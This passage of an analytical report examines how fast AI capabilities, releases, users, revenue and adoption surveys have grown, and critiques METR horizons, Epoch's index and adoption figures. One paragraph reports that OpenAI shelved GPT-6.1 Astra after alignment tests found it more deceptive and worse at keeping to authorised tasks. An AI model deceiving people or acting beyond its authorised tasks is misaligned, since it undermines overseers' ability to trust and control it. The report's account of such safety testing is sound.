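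But growth was just as quick beyond that range. In the 11 months or slightly more between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 3.2 months. Even at the lower bound of Opus 4.6's interval, the doubling time would be under five months. The evidence for exponential growth on this scale is therefore good, although the exact rate is uncertain.

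### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the first version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because few models have taken all the same tests. Epoch instead assumes that each model has a single ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

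A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known results. This puts old and new models on the same scale even if they have no test in common, as long as other models were run on tests from both periods. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two.

The best score rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first step-by-step reasoning model, the best score among such models has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI fits a straight line to each group. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, half a point above the line for reasoning models. No model had beaten that score by mid-August, when the line had reached 164.5, but a two-point gap is well within the expected scatter.

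Over the same years, training compute grew about 5× a year, so the index sped up without a matching change in the growth of compute. Individual models' scores also did not closely follow their training compute. Grok 4 used a record amount of training compute but scored 146.9, no better than OpenAI's o3, which was three months older. Every 2026 Claude model in the index scored at least 152, although most were trained with less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute.

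Whether progress sped up in 2024 is less certain. Epoch AI first estimated that growth in the index sped up by 90% from April of that year, and growth in METR's horizons by 40% from October. Its later analysis found a speed-up in three of four measures. The fourth was based on WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on such conditions, which may explain the result. The analysis might also have missed a speed-up because the test had only about a year of earlier data.

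The measures that did speed up may share a bias. *General capability* points out that researchers write tests for tasks models are starting to do, and developers then train models to do those tasks. If developers put more effort into coding and mathematics, which are easy to score automatically, the ECI and the time horizon would speed up together even if abilities in general did not. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement between two independent measures would be.

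### The OECD's five levels

*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) takes a broader approach, covering nine abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Experts describe five levels for each, from tasks that computers solved long ago to performance equivalent to a human's, and judge which level the best systems have reached. In late 2024 they put language, creativity, knowledge and vision at level 3 and the other five at level 2.

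These ratings cover physical and social abilities that the ECI and METR largely leave out, but they are much too coarse to calculate a growth rate from. The levels are ranked, but nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, and a system can improve a great deal without moving up a level. The ratings are also old, and the top of the ECI has since risen by more than 25 points, more than twice its rise in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

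### Exponential on one scale, linear on another

The following models have scores on both METR's scale and Epoch's.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 142 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 155 |

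From the first row to the last, the time horizon rose about 200-fold and the index rose by 29 points. A 200-fold rise is 7.7 doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 3.75 points. At that exchange rate, 14 points a year is

14 ÷ 3.75 ≈ 3.7 doublings a year

or one every 3.2 months, and 6 points a year is one every seven and a half months. These are close to the doubling times METR measured for recent models and for the whole period since 2019. The straight line on Epoch's chart and the exponential on METR's describe nearly the same progress.

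Only differences between ECI scores have meaning, and even those depend on the formula Epoch chose. Opus 4.6 scores 155 and GPT-4 scores 126, which is 23% higher, but this doesn't mean Opus 4.6 is 23% more able. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the scores would be 55 and 26, and the same rise would more than double the score. *General capability* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

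The time horizon is measured in hours, a real unit with a true zero, so it seems the more natural scale. However, human time is only a proxy for difficulty, as the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows, and a ten-hour task is not necessarily worth ten times as much as a one-hour task.

"AI abilities are growing exponentially" is therefore true of the length of software tasks and false of the ECI.

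### How quickly benchmarks fall

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Top scores on several difficult benchmarks have risen from near zero to saturation, or most of the way there, in two years or less.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 12% (April 2024) | 75% (March 2026) |
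| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3%, or 100% with an adapted setup (November 2026) |

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer programs. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the early score and says that people completed about 72% of the tasks. The later score is OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's score on a revised version of the tier. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

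ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and almost 30 percentage points more with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A score therefore describes the model together with the software around it. A comparison with March should use the 70.3%, which is still a very large rise in eight months.

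A rapid rise in a benchmark score is not by itself evidence that progress is speeding up. In Epoch's formula, a model's expected score follows an S-curve as its ability increases, so the score climbs quickly in the middle of its range even if ability grows at a constant rate. Researchers also tend to write tests that current models only just fail, since they would learn nothing from a much harder test for years. How long a benchmark stays useful therefore depends a lot on how hard its makers made it.

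The scores are more useful for showing how capable models have become than for measuring their progress. A system that solves nearly all of a set of very hard mathematics problems is very good at solving such problems, whatever unit is right for measuring its improvement.

### Contamination, narrow tasks and uneven ability

Training data can include a test's questions or answers, a problem known as contamination. A model can then score well by recalling an answer instead of working it out. The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. METR, for example, runs its private tasks only with model providers that agree not to store the data. Developers can still train on similar problems, which raises scores more than it raises ability on other tasks. Contamination could inflate individual results, but it is unlikely to explain a rise across dozens of tests, some private and some written after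 developers had collected their models' training data.

A more serious objection is that the tasks are narrow. A computer can score METR's software tasks automatically, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on tasks that can be scored this way. Most jobs, by contrast, involve other people, unclear goals and results that take judgment to assess. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and score much lower when people assess the work as a whole.

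The November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI also tested six models on tasks from its own work, as described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

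In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. When the comparison is between the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

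Part of this gap comes from how the comparison was made. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another scale, not measured by METR, and real work includes requests that nobody could complete as written. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. But four months is a short period, and staff may give a better model harder work, which would hold down its success rate. Even so, a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, so a one-week horizon on METR's tasks doesn't show that a model can do a week of an employee's job.

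The usual reply is that time horizons differ between kinds of work but grow at similar rates. METR found exponential growth in other domains too, from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If horizons grow at the same rate in every domain, a domain where they are 30 times shorter is about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. This reply is reasonable for domains with clear measures of success. It is weakest for judgment and other work that is hard to score, where hardly any data series is long enough to show a trend.

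### Whether earlier technologies have a comparable record

No earlier technology has a data series like the ECI or the time horizon. The long records for engines, batteries and telecoms each measure one physical function, such as power per kilogram, in a unit that means the same thing over a century. Nobody tracked the range of jobs an electric motor could do, or how long a person would have needed to do each one.

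Chess programs have ratings that go back decades and are based on games against human players or other programs. A difference in rating corresponds to a chance of winning, so it has a definite meaning. But the ratings measure only skill at chess, and a program could become unbeatable at chess without being able to do anything else.

A time horizon is meaningful only for a particular set of tasks, and no set would be fair to both GPT-6 Astra and ENIAC, an American electronic computer completed in 1945. ENIAC took about 30 seconds to calculate the path of a shell, which took a person with a desk calculator about 20 hours. Each step of the calculation depends on the one before, so several people couldn't simply divide the work. By METR's method, ENIAC had a horizon of at least 20 hours on that task, longer than METR could reliably measure for any AI model until late 2026. Its horizon would have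 been zero on nearly every task in METR's collection.

Earlier machines have no comparable measures of general ability, so such measures can't settle whether AI systems are improving faster than those machines did. Writers who set METR's chart beside Moore's law are comparing the length of a task with the number of transistors on a chip. The falling cost of a fixed level of performance is a fairer basis for comparison. Ability tests are better suited to comparing newer AI models with older ones. On the tasks they cover, the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023.

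## Company figures on releases, users and revenue

A better model has little effect outside its developer until the company releases it and people use it. Writers who say that companies deploy AI unusually fast may mean that new models follow one another quickly, that companies release models soon after finishing them, or that users and revenue grow quickly after release. Nearly all the evidence on these points comes from the companies.

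### The gap between models

The table lists each new model generation from three leading developers, along with the main releases before the next generation. A model counts as a new generation if its name has a new whole number.

| New generation | Released | Months since the last | Main releases before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | – | GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT (November 2022) |
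| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 | GPT-4o (May 2024), o1 (September 2024), GPT-4.5 (February 2025), o3 (April 2025) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026), GPT-5.6 (July 2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 13 | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude | March 2023 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 4 | – |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | 8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) |
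| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 14 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 13 | Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| **Google** | | | |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | – | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 11 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by October 2026 | 11 at most | Neon (November 2026) |

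The time between model generations has clearly shortened only at OpenAI. It has lengthened at Anthropic and hardly changed at Google. All three companies now release a new generation about once a year, as Apple has done with the iPhone since 2007.

Counting the releases in between, however, suggests that gaps have shortened modestly. OpenAI's listed models came just under six months apart on average from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and have come just under four months apart since then. Google's average fell from nearly six months to four after Gemini 3, and Anthropic's from about five months to four and a half after Claude 4. These averages depend on which releases count as important, and the table leaves out many smaller updates.

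Shorter gaps between releases mean faster progress only if each step is as large as before. The estimates given earlier put GPT-4's training compute at nearly 70 times GPT-3's, and GPT-6 Astra's at almost 50 times GPT-4's. The second increase spans two generations, so it averages about sevenfold for each. Companies choose their own version numbers, and a new number now stands for a smaller increase in compute than it did in 2023.

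### From finished model to public release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the system card, the safety document it published with the model. It released the model to the public seven months later. Companies rarely publish the date training ends, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap between training and release has shortened. The date is also somewhat arbitrary, because developers continue to train and adjust a model after the main run.

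Companies do not always release models as fast as they can. In the clearest recent case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, having planned to release it in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

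OpenAI benefits from appearing careful, but shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, so the statement deserves some weight. The table of releases doesn't show this episode. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and a reader who saw only those dates would conclude that OpenAI was speeding up.

### The 100 million users of January 2023

The best-known figure for the speed of AI adoption, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, comes from the bank UBS, not OpenAI. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, using data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. The claim spread through a Reuters news story about the study, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) reports that the bank's note gave the number as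 123 million monthly unique visitors.

Reuters also reported Similarweb's daily average for January, about 13 million unique visitors. Over 31 days that makes about 400 million daily visits:

13 million × 31 ≈ 400 million

This fits either 100 million different visitors who each came on four days or 200 million who each came on two. The monthly total therefore depends on an estimate of how often people returned. It also counts anyone who opened the site once out of curiosity.

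*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, uses OpenAI's records to report that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly logged-in users one year after launch. This figure and the UBS estimate can both be right, because a weekly count leaves out people who visit once a month or try the site and never return. But treating the UBS estimate as a count of regular users would date the 100 million milestone many months too early.

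UBS also described the record more cautiously than the headlines did. Its analysts wrote that "we cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app". AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown substantially faster than ChatGPT in 2016, even relative to the number of internet users at the time. The game had months of publicity before its launch, while ChatGPT had almost none. Meta's social network Threads, which people could join with their existing Instagram accounts, broke the supposed record in July 2023 by passing 100 million sign-ups in five days.

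### User counts since then

The next table combines the figures from Chatterji and colleagues with later company announcements reported in Dataconomy's *ChatGPT reaches 800m weekly active users* (2025), AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

| Date | Users | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | over 100 million | weekly, logged in |
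| November 2024 | almost 350 million | weekly, logged in |
| March 2025 | 500 million | weekly |
| July 2025 | over 700 million | weekly, including people not logged in |
| October 2025 | 800 million | weekly |
| February 2026 | 900 million | weekly |
| July 2026 | over 1 billion | "active", across all OpenAI products |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | weekly |

Growth has slowed in percentage terms. The number of users rose about 2.3-fold in the 11 months to October 2025 and 1.5-fold in the next 11. The number added fell only slightly, from about 450 million in the first period to about 400 million in the second. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

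ChatGPT reached a billion users faster than Facebook did. AFP puts Facebook's time at six years, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts it at eight and a half. The two figures probably use different starting dates, since Facebook opened at Harvard University in 2004 and to the general public in 2006. It reached a billion users in 2012. ChatGPT's figure counts weekly users, which is a stricter measure than Facebook's monthly users. But roughly 2.4 billion people were online in 2012, compared with about 6 billion now, so Facebook's billion was about 40% of all internet users and ChatGPT's first billion was about 17%.

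None of these figures is a count of distinct people. Chatterji and colleagues explain that OpenAI identifies logged-in users by email address and everyone else by browser cookie, a small file that a website stores on a device. Someone who has two accounts, or who uses a phone and a laptop in the same week without logging in, is therefore counted twice. OpenAI has allowed people to use the service without logging in since April 2024, but Radar Digital notes that the company has not made clear when it began counting them. Double counting at a constant rate would inflate the total but not the growth rate, while adding a new group of users would inflate both. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many different people the 1.2 billion represents.

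Message counts are better evidence that people find the product useful. Daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans rose 5.8-fold, from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, faster than the number of users grew. By July 2025 the average weekly user sent about 26 messages a week. Chatterji and colleagues also found that people who had signed up early were sending more messages than before, so the rise did not come only from newcomers. Most of the growth was in messages unrelated to work, whose share rose from 53% to 73%, although work messages also more than tripled.

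By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users, about one in twelve of its weekly active users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

### How fast revenue has grown

Until recently, most revenue figures for AI companies were leaks. Reporters usually quote annualized revenue, or run rate. A company calculates this by scaling up its revenue for a quarter, a month or even a single day to a full year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's version adds current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its services. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue over the past year.

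OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) estimates this growth at 3.2× a year. Growth was slightly faster after that, and annualized revenue reached almost $50 billion in September 2026.

Anthropic has grown much faster from a smaller base. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), and was $17 billion in the third quarter alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). These figures come from Anthropic's filing to go public. They are much stronger evidence than leaked run rates because US law makes a company liable for false statements in such a filing.

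The next table compares both companies with earlier fast-growing companies. The figures for Google and Zoom come from Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found seven US companies in fifty years that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within a decade.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
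| Anthropic | late 2024 to third quarter of 2026 | 86-fold rise in quarterly revenue | about 13× |
| Zoom | the pandemic | roughly fourfold rise | about 4× |
| OpenAI | end of 2023 to November 2026 | $2 billion to $50 billion, annualized | 3.0× |
| Google | 2002 to 2005 | $0.4 billion to $6 billion | 2.5× |
| Seven large US companies | seven to ten years each | $10 billion to $100 billion | 1.3× (median) |

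Tesla and Meta were the fastest of the seven, each taking seven years. At their average pace, growing from $13 billion to $50 billion would take about four years, but OpenAI did it in 13 months. Stanford HAI also finds that OpenAI grew faster than Uber, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna in the years after each passed $1 billion, though it calls its AI revenue figures "directional rather than precise". Few if any companies of OpenAI's size have grown this fast.

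Growth like this can still end suddenly. Moderna's covid vaccine raised its revenue above $18 billion, but by 2024 its revenue had fallen to about $3 billion.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Forlini, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes this partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2. The outside tracker TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, also found slow growth but estimated a higher total of $56 billion on 25 November, up just 1.9% from 2 October.

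Two flat months are too few to establish a new trend, especially after a quarter in which revenue grew 50%, according to Landymore. Even including those months, OpenAI's revenue grew at a rate of about 2.9× a year from August 2025.

Anthropic's growth also slowed, though much less. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, calculate that the third quarter was the first in which the company's revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the quarter before. Combined with the first-half total, this implies that revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and rose by about 50% at most in the third. Growth of 50% every quarter would still multiply revenue about fivefold in a year.

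How long such growth can last depends on its cause. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* distinguishes between growth from better models and growth from more people adopting existing ones, which slows after a few years. TickerTrends' figures for the autumn are consistent with new models contributing to growth. Its estimate rose 13% in the four weeks around the release of GPT-6 Astra, then hardly changed when customers showed little enthusiasm for GPT-6.2. But this evidence covers only two releases, and competition from Anthropic and Google could also explain the pattern.

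### Whose sales count

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the same reporter corrected the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

The difference comes from how the two companies count sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, under which the treatment depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI's investors had wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI's revenue was recalculated by Anthropic's method, which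 gave $70 billion.

Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in September when their revenue was calculated by the same method. Different methods make Anthropic look far ahead, because its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's $50 billion. Switching methods in the middle of a series would be more misleading. Comparing OpenAI's $13 billion of August 2025 with the $70 billion, for example, would have put growth at 4.7× a year instead of 3.5×.

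Revenue is also an imperfect measure of use. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% within weeks of its release, so customers could use it four times as much and still pay less. OpenAI and Anthropic also still depend on investors' money. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, when its compute bill alone was nearly $10 billion, and Forlini cites a forecast that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in 2026.

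### A free website and a telephone network

Companies choose which numbers to publish and can change which ones they use. OpenAI has announced weekly users for most of ChatGPT's history, but in July 2026 it announced "active" users without giving a period. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Radar Digital, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since told employees to prioritise a measure of future revenue, which makes user numbers less important. Surveys, which count people instead of accounts, avoid some of these problems.

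Even with better counts, it would be hard to compare ChatGPT with the telephone or the car, mainly because ChatGPT is a website with a free version, and its users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. Other industries had built most of the networks and sold most of the devices over the previous thirty years. A household that wanted a telephone needed someone to run a wire to the house, and the telephone was of little use until other households had one. A car cost many months' wages and needed roads and fuel. The fairest comparisons for ChatGPT's first months are Pokémon GO and Threads, which also relied on existing devices and networks and grew faster.

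Using a free service also takes less commitment. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers asked American users how much they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. In early 2026 the median answer was $11.40, so half of users would have given them up for that amount or less. The average was $125, because a minority valued the tools very highly. Both numbers had risen since 2025, when the median was $3.40.

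Defenders of the comparison reply that AI spreads fast partly because it is easy to distribute, so it makes no sense to subtract that advantage. Every technology builds on earlier ones, they argue. The early internet reached homes over existing telephone lines, and nobody discounts its growth for that reason. A company can also deliver an improved model to a billion people overnight, whereas a better car engine reaches drivers only as they replace their cars.

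This reply is right if the question is how soon AI will affect people, because the effects arrive just as quickly whatever the reason AI spread easily. It is weaker if fast adoption is taken as evidence that AI is more useful or important than the telephone was. People can try a free website in a minute and abandon it just as easily, so the number who have tried it is a poor measure of how much they would pay, or change their work, to keep it.

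## Surveys of how many people and firms use AI

Surveys of businesses in 2025 put the share using AI anywhere from about 10% to 88%, depending on who answered and what they were asked.

The 2026 AI Index reports that generative AI reached 53% adoption in three years, faster than the personal computer (PC) or the internet. Writers who compare AI with earlier technologies often cite this figure, which covers only Americans aged 18 to 64. Readers can easily mistake it for a world figure, because Stanford HAI calls it "population-level adoption" and names no country in the headline, and summaries such as Lynch's repeat it as a share of "the population". Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives a world figure of 16.3% of working-age people at the end of 2025, less than a third as high.

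The 53% comes from a survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who publish the results every quarter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026). Stanford HAI pooled the results for each year, and the four quarters of 2025 average 52.6%.

### How the survey works

Bick, Blandin and Deming modelled the survey questions in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) on the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of jobs, which began asking workers in October 1984 whether they directly used a computer for their job. The economists ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then about use outside work. Anyone who says yes to either question counts as a user, however rarely they use it.

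*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes an online survey that about 5,000 people answer each quarter. Qualtrics, a survey company, recruits them from its panel of about 15 million members, who are paid $1.65 to $2.75 for each completed survey. The panel is not a random sample of Americans, so Qualtrics invites people in proportions that match the population by age, education, income and other traits. It also discards responses from anyone who answers suspiciously fast. The economists then weight the answers to correct for remaining differences from the population. In late 2024, people with no education beyond high school made up 37.1% of the population but 32.9% of respondents, so each of their answers had to count about 1.13 times on average.

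People who take paid surveys online may be more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and education, and weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measures. The best check is a survey by the Pew Research Center, which recruits people by random postal address and includes those without internet access. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes Pew's finding, published in March 2024, that 23% of US adults had used ChatGPT. Later that year, Bick and colleagues found that 28% of people aged 18 to 64 used it. The two figures are consistent, since ChatGPT was growing and Pew's sample includes older people, few of whom had tried it. However, this comparison checks only ChatGPT use, not the total for all generative AI.

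The estimates have also changed after publication. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) put use in August 2024 at 39.4%, and the current series gives 44.6% for the same quarter. With 5,000 respondents, sampling error would typically be no more than about 1.4 percentage points. The economists' choices in processing the answers can therefore change an estimate more than sampling error does.

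### Where the clocks start

Bick and colleagues date each technology from its first mass-market product. For computers, this is the IBM PC of August 1981, which sold more than a million units. For the internet, it is April 1995, when the US government retired its backbone network and commercial traffic took over. For generative AI, it is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

These dates are reasonable, but others are possible. Apple began selling the Apple II in 1977, many people first saw the web through the Mosaic browser of 1993, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. The table shows how long each technology took to reach about 40% of Americans, counting from each set of dates.

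| Technology | Usual start | Time to about 40% | Earlier start | Time to about 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1981 | 12 years | 1977 | 16 years |
| Internet | 1995 | 5 years | 1993 | 7 years |
| Generative AI | 2022 | under 2 years | 2020 | about 4 years |

AI comes first in every combination of these dates. Its lead is smallest, about a year, when AI is measured from GPT-3 and the internet from 1995. AI would fall behind the internet only if it were measured from 2019 or earlier, when hardly anyone outside research used such models.

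The older data have gaps whichever date is chosen. The government did not ask about computers until 1984, so data for the PC's first three years are missing, and the first data point is about 20%. For the early internet, the economists use figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which cover people of all ages. Children and retired people probably used the internet less than working-age adults did, so these figures somewhat understate how quickly working-age adults adopted it.

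At work, generative AI's lead over the PC was small at first. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC was released, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT was released, 26% used generative AI for theirs. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* therefore described adoption at work as "as fast as" the PC's when it was a working paper, but the version published in 2026 describes it as faster. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the share using generative AI had reached 41%. The comparison may overstate PC use, because the 1984 question covered any computer, and some workers were probably using terminals connected to mainframes, which large employers had owned for years.

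### About ten points a year

| Quarter | Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% |

The share rose 17.2 points in seven quarters, or 9.8 points a year, and the rise was close to linear. Quarterly gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.9 points, but sampling error could account for much of that variation.

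When a share rises in a straight line, its percentage growth slows. A gain of ten points was 22% growth when the share was 45%, and is 16% now that it is 62%. Adoption must also have been much faster before the survey began, because the share reached 44.6% within 21 months of ChatGPT's release, or about 25 points a year if almost nobody used generative AI before then. Most of AI's lead over earlier technologies therefore comes from before the survey. Growth since then has still been faster than the internet's, which was about 7 points a year between its second and fifth years.

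Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares three recent surveys of generative AI use at work. Two, including the one by Bick and colleagues, show the share of workers using it still rising towards 50%, but the third shows a decline.

### Why the same AI Index says 28.3%

The chapter of the AI Index that gives the 53% also puts US adoption at 28.3%, in 24th place. This second figure comes from Microsoft. Stanford HAI introduces Microsoft's numbers as "survey-based estimates", which is wrong, because Microsoft asks nobody anything. Misra and colleagues, who work at the company, calculate them from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send back:

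AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

For the first term, they count the Windows users who visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month, because these people probably do most of their computing elsewhere. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) clarifies that the 90 minutes includes all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI.

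Many users, particularly in parts of Europe, refuse to share their data. Where a country's rate of agreement is below the world average, Misra and colleagues blend its result with the global one. If the rate is half the average, the country's own data get half the weight, so a raw share of 40% would become 30% if the global share were 20%. This makes the estimates more stable but pulls those for countries with little data towards the global average.

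The second term comes from the number of active Windows devices, adjusted for Windows' share of the market and divided by the working-age population. The third relies on the ratio of phone to computer traffic on the web as a whole. Suppose 20% of people use AI on a computer and phones carry 0.8 times as much traffic as computers. The method assumes that 16% use AI on a phone and that using one device has no bearing on using the other, so 20% of the 16%, or 3.2%, use both. The total is

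20 + 16 − 3.2 = 32.8%

Misra and colleagues accept that the true overlap is probably larger, and expect their method to overestimate use slightly. The overestimate could be larger than they expect, since the total in this example would be 20% if everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer.

In the second half of 2025 the survey put American use at about 55%, nearly twice Microsoft's 28.3%. Occasional users explain little of the gap, because nearly 90% of people who say they use generative AI do so every week. Differences in coverage probably explain more of it. Microsoft's measure leaves out AI features built into other software, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) points out. Microsoft also assumes that Mac users behave like Windows users, and that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same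 way as other web use. The survey may overstate use if respondents count the AI summaries above their search results.

Microsoft's figures seem somewhat low at the world level. They put users of any AI service at 18.8% of working-age people, or roughly a billion, in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT alone that September. OpenAI counts some people twice, however, so the true gap is smaller.

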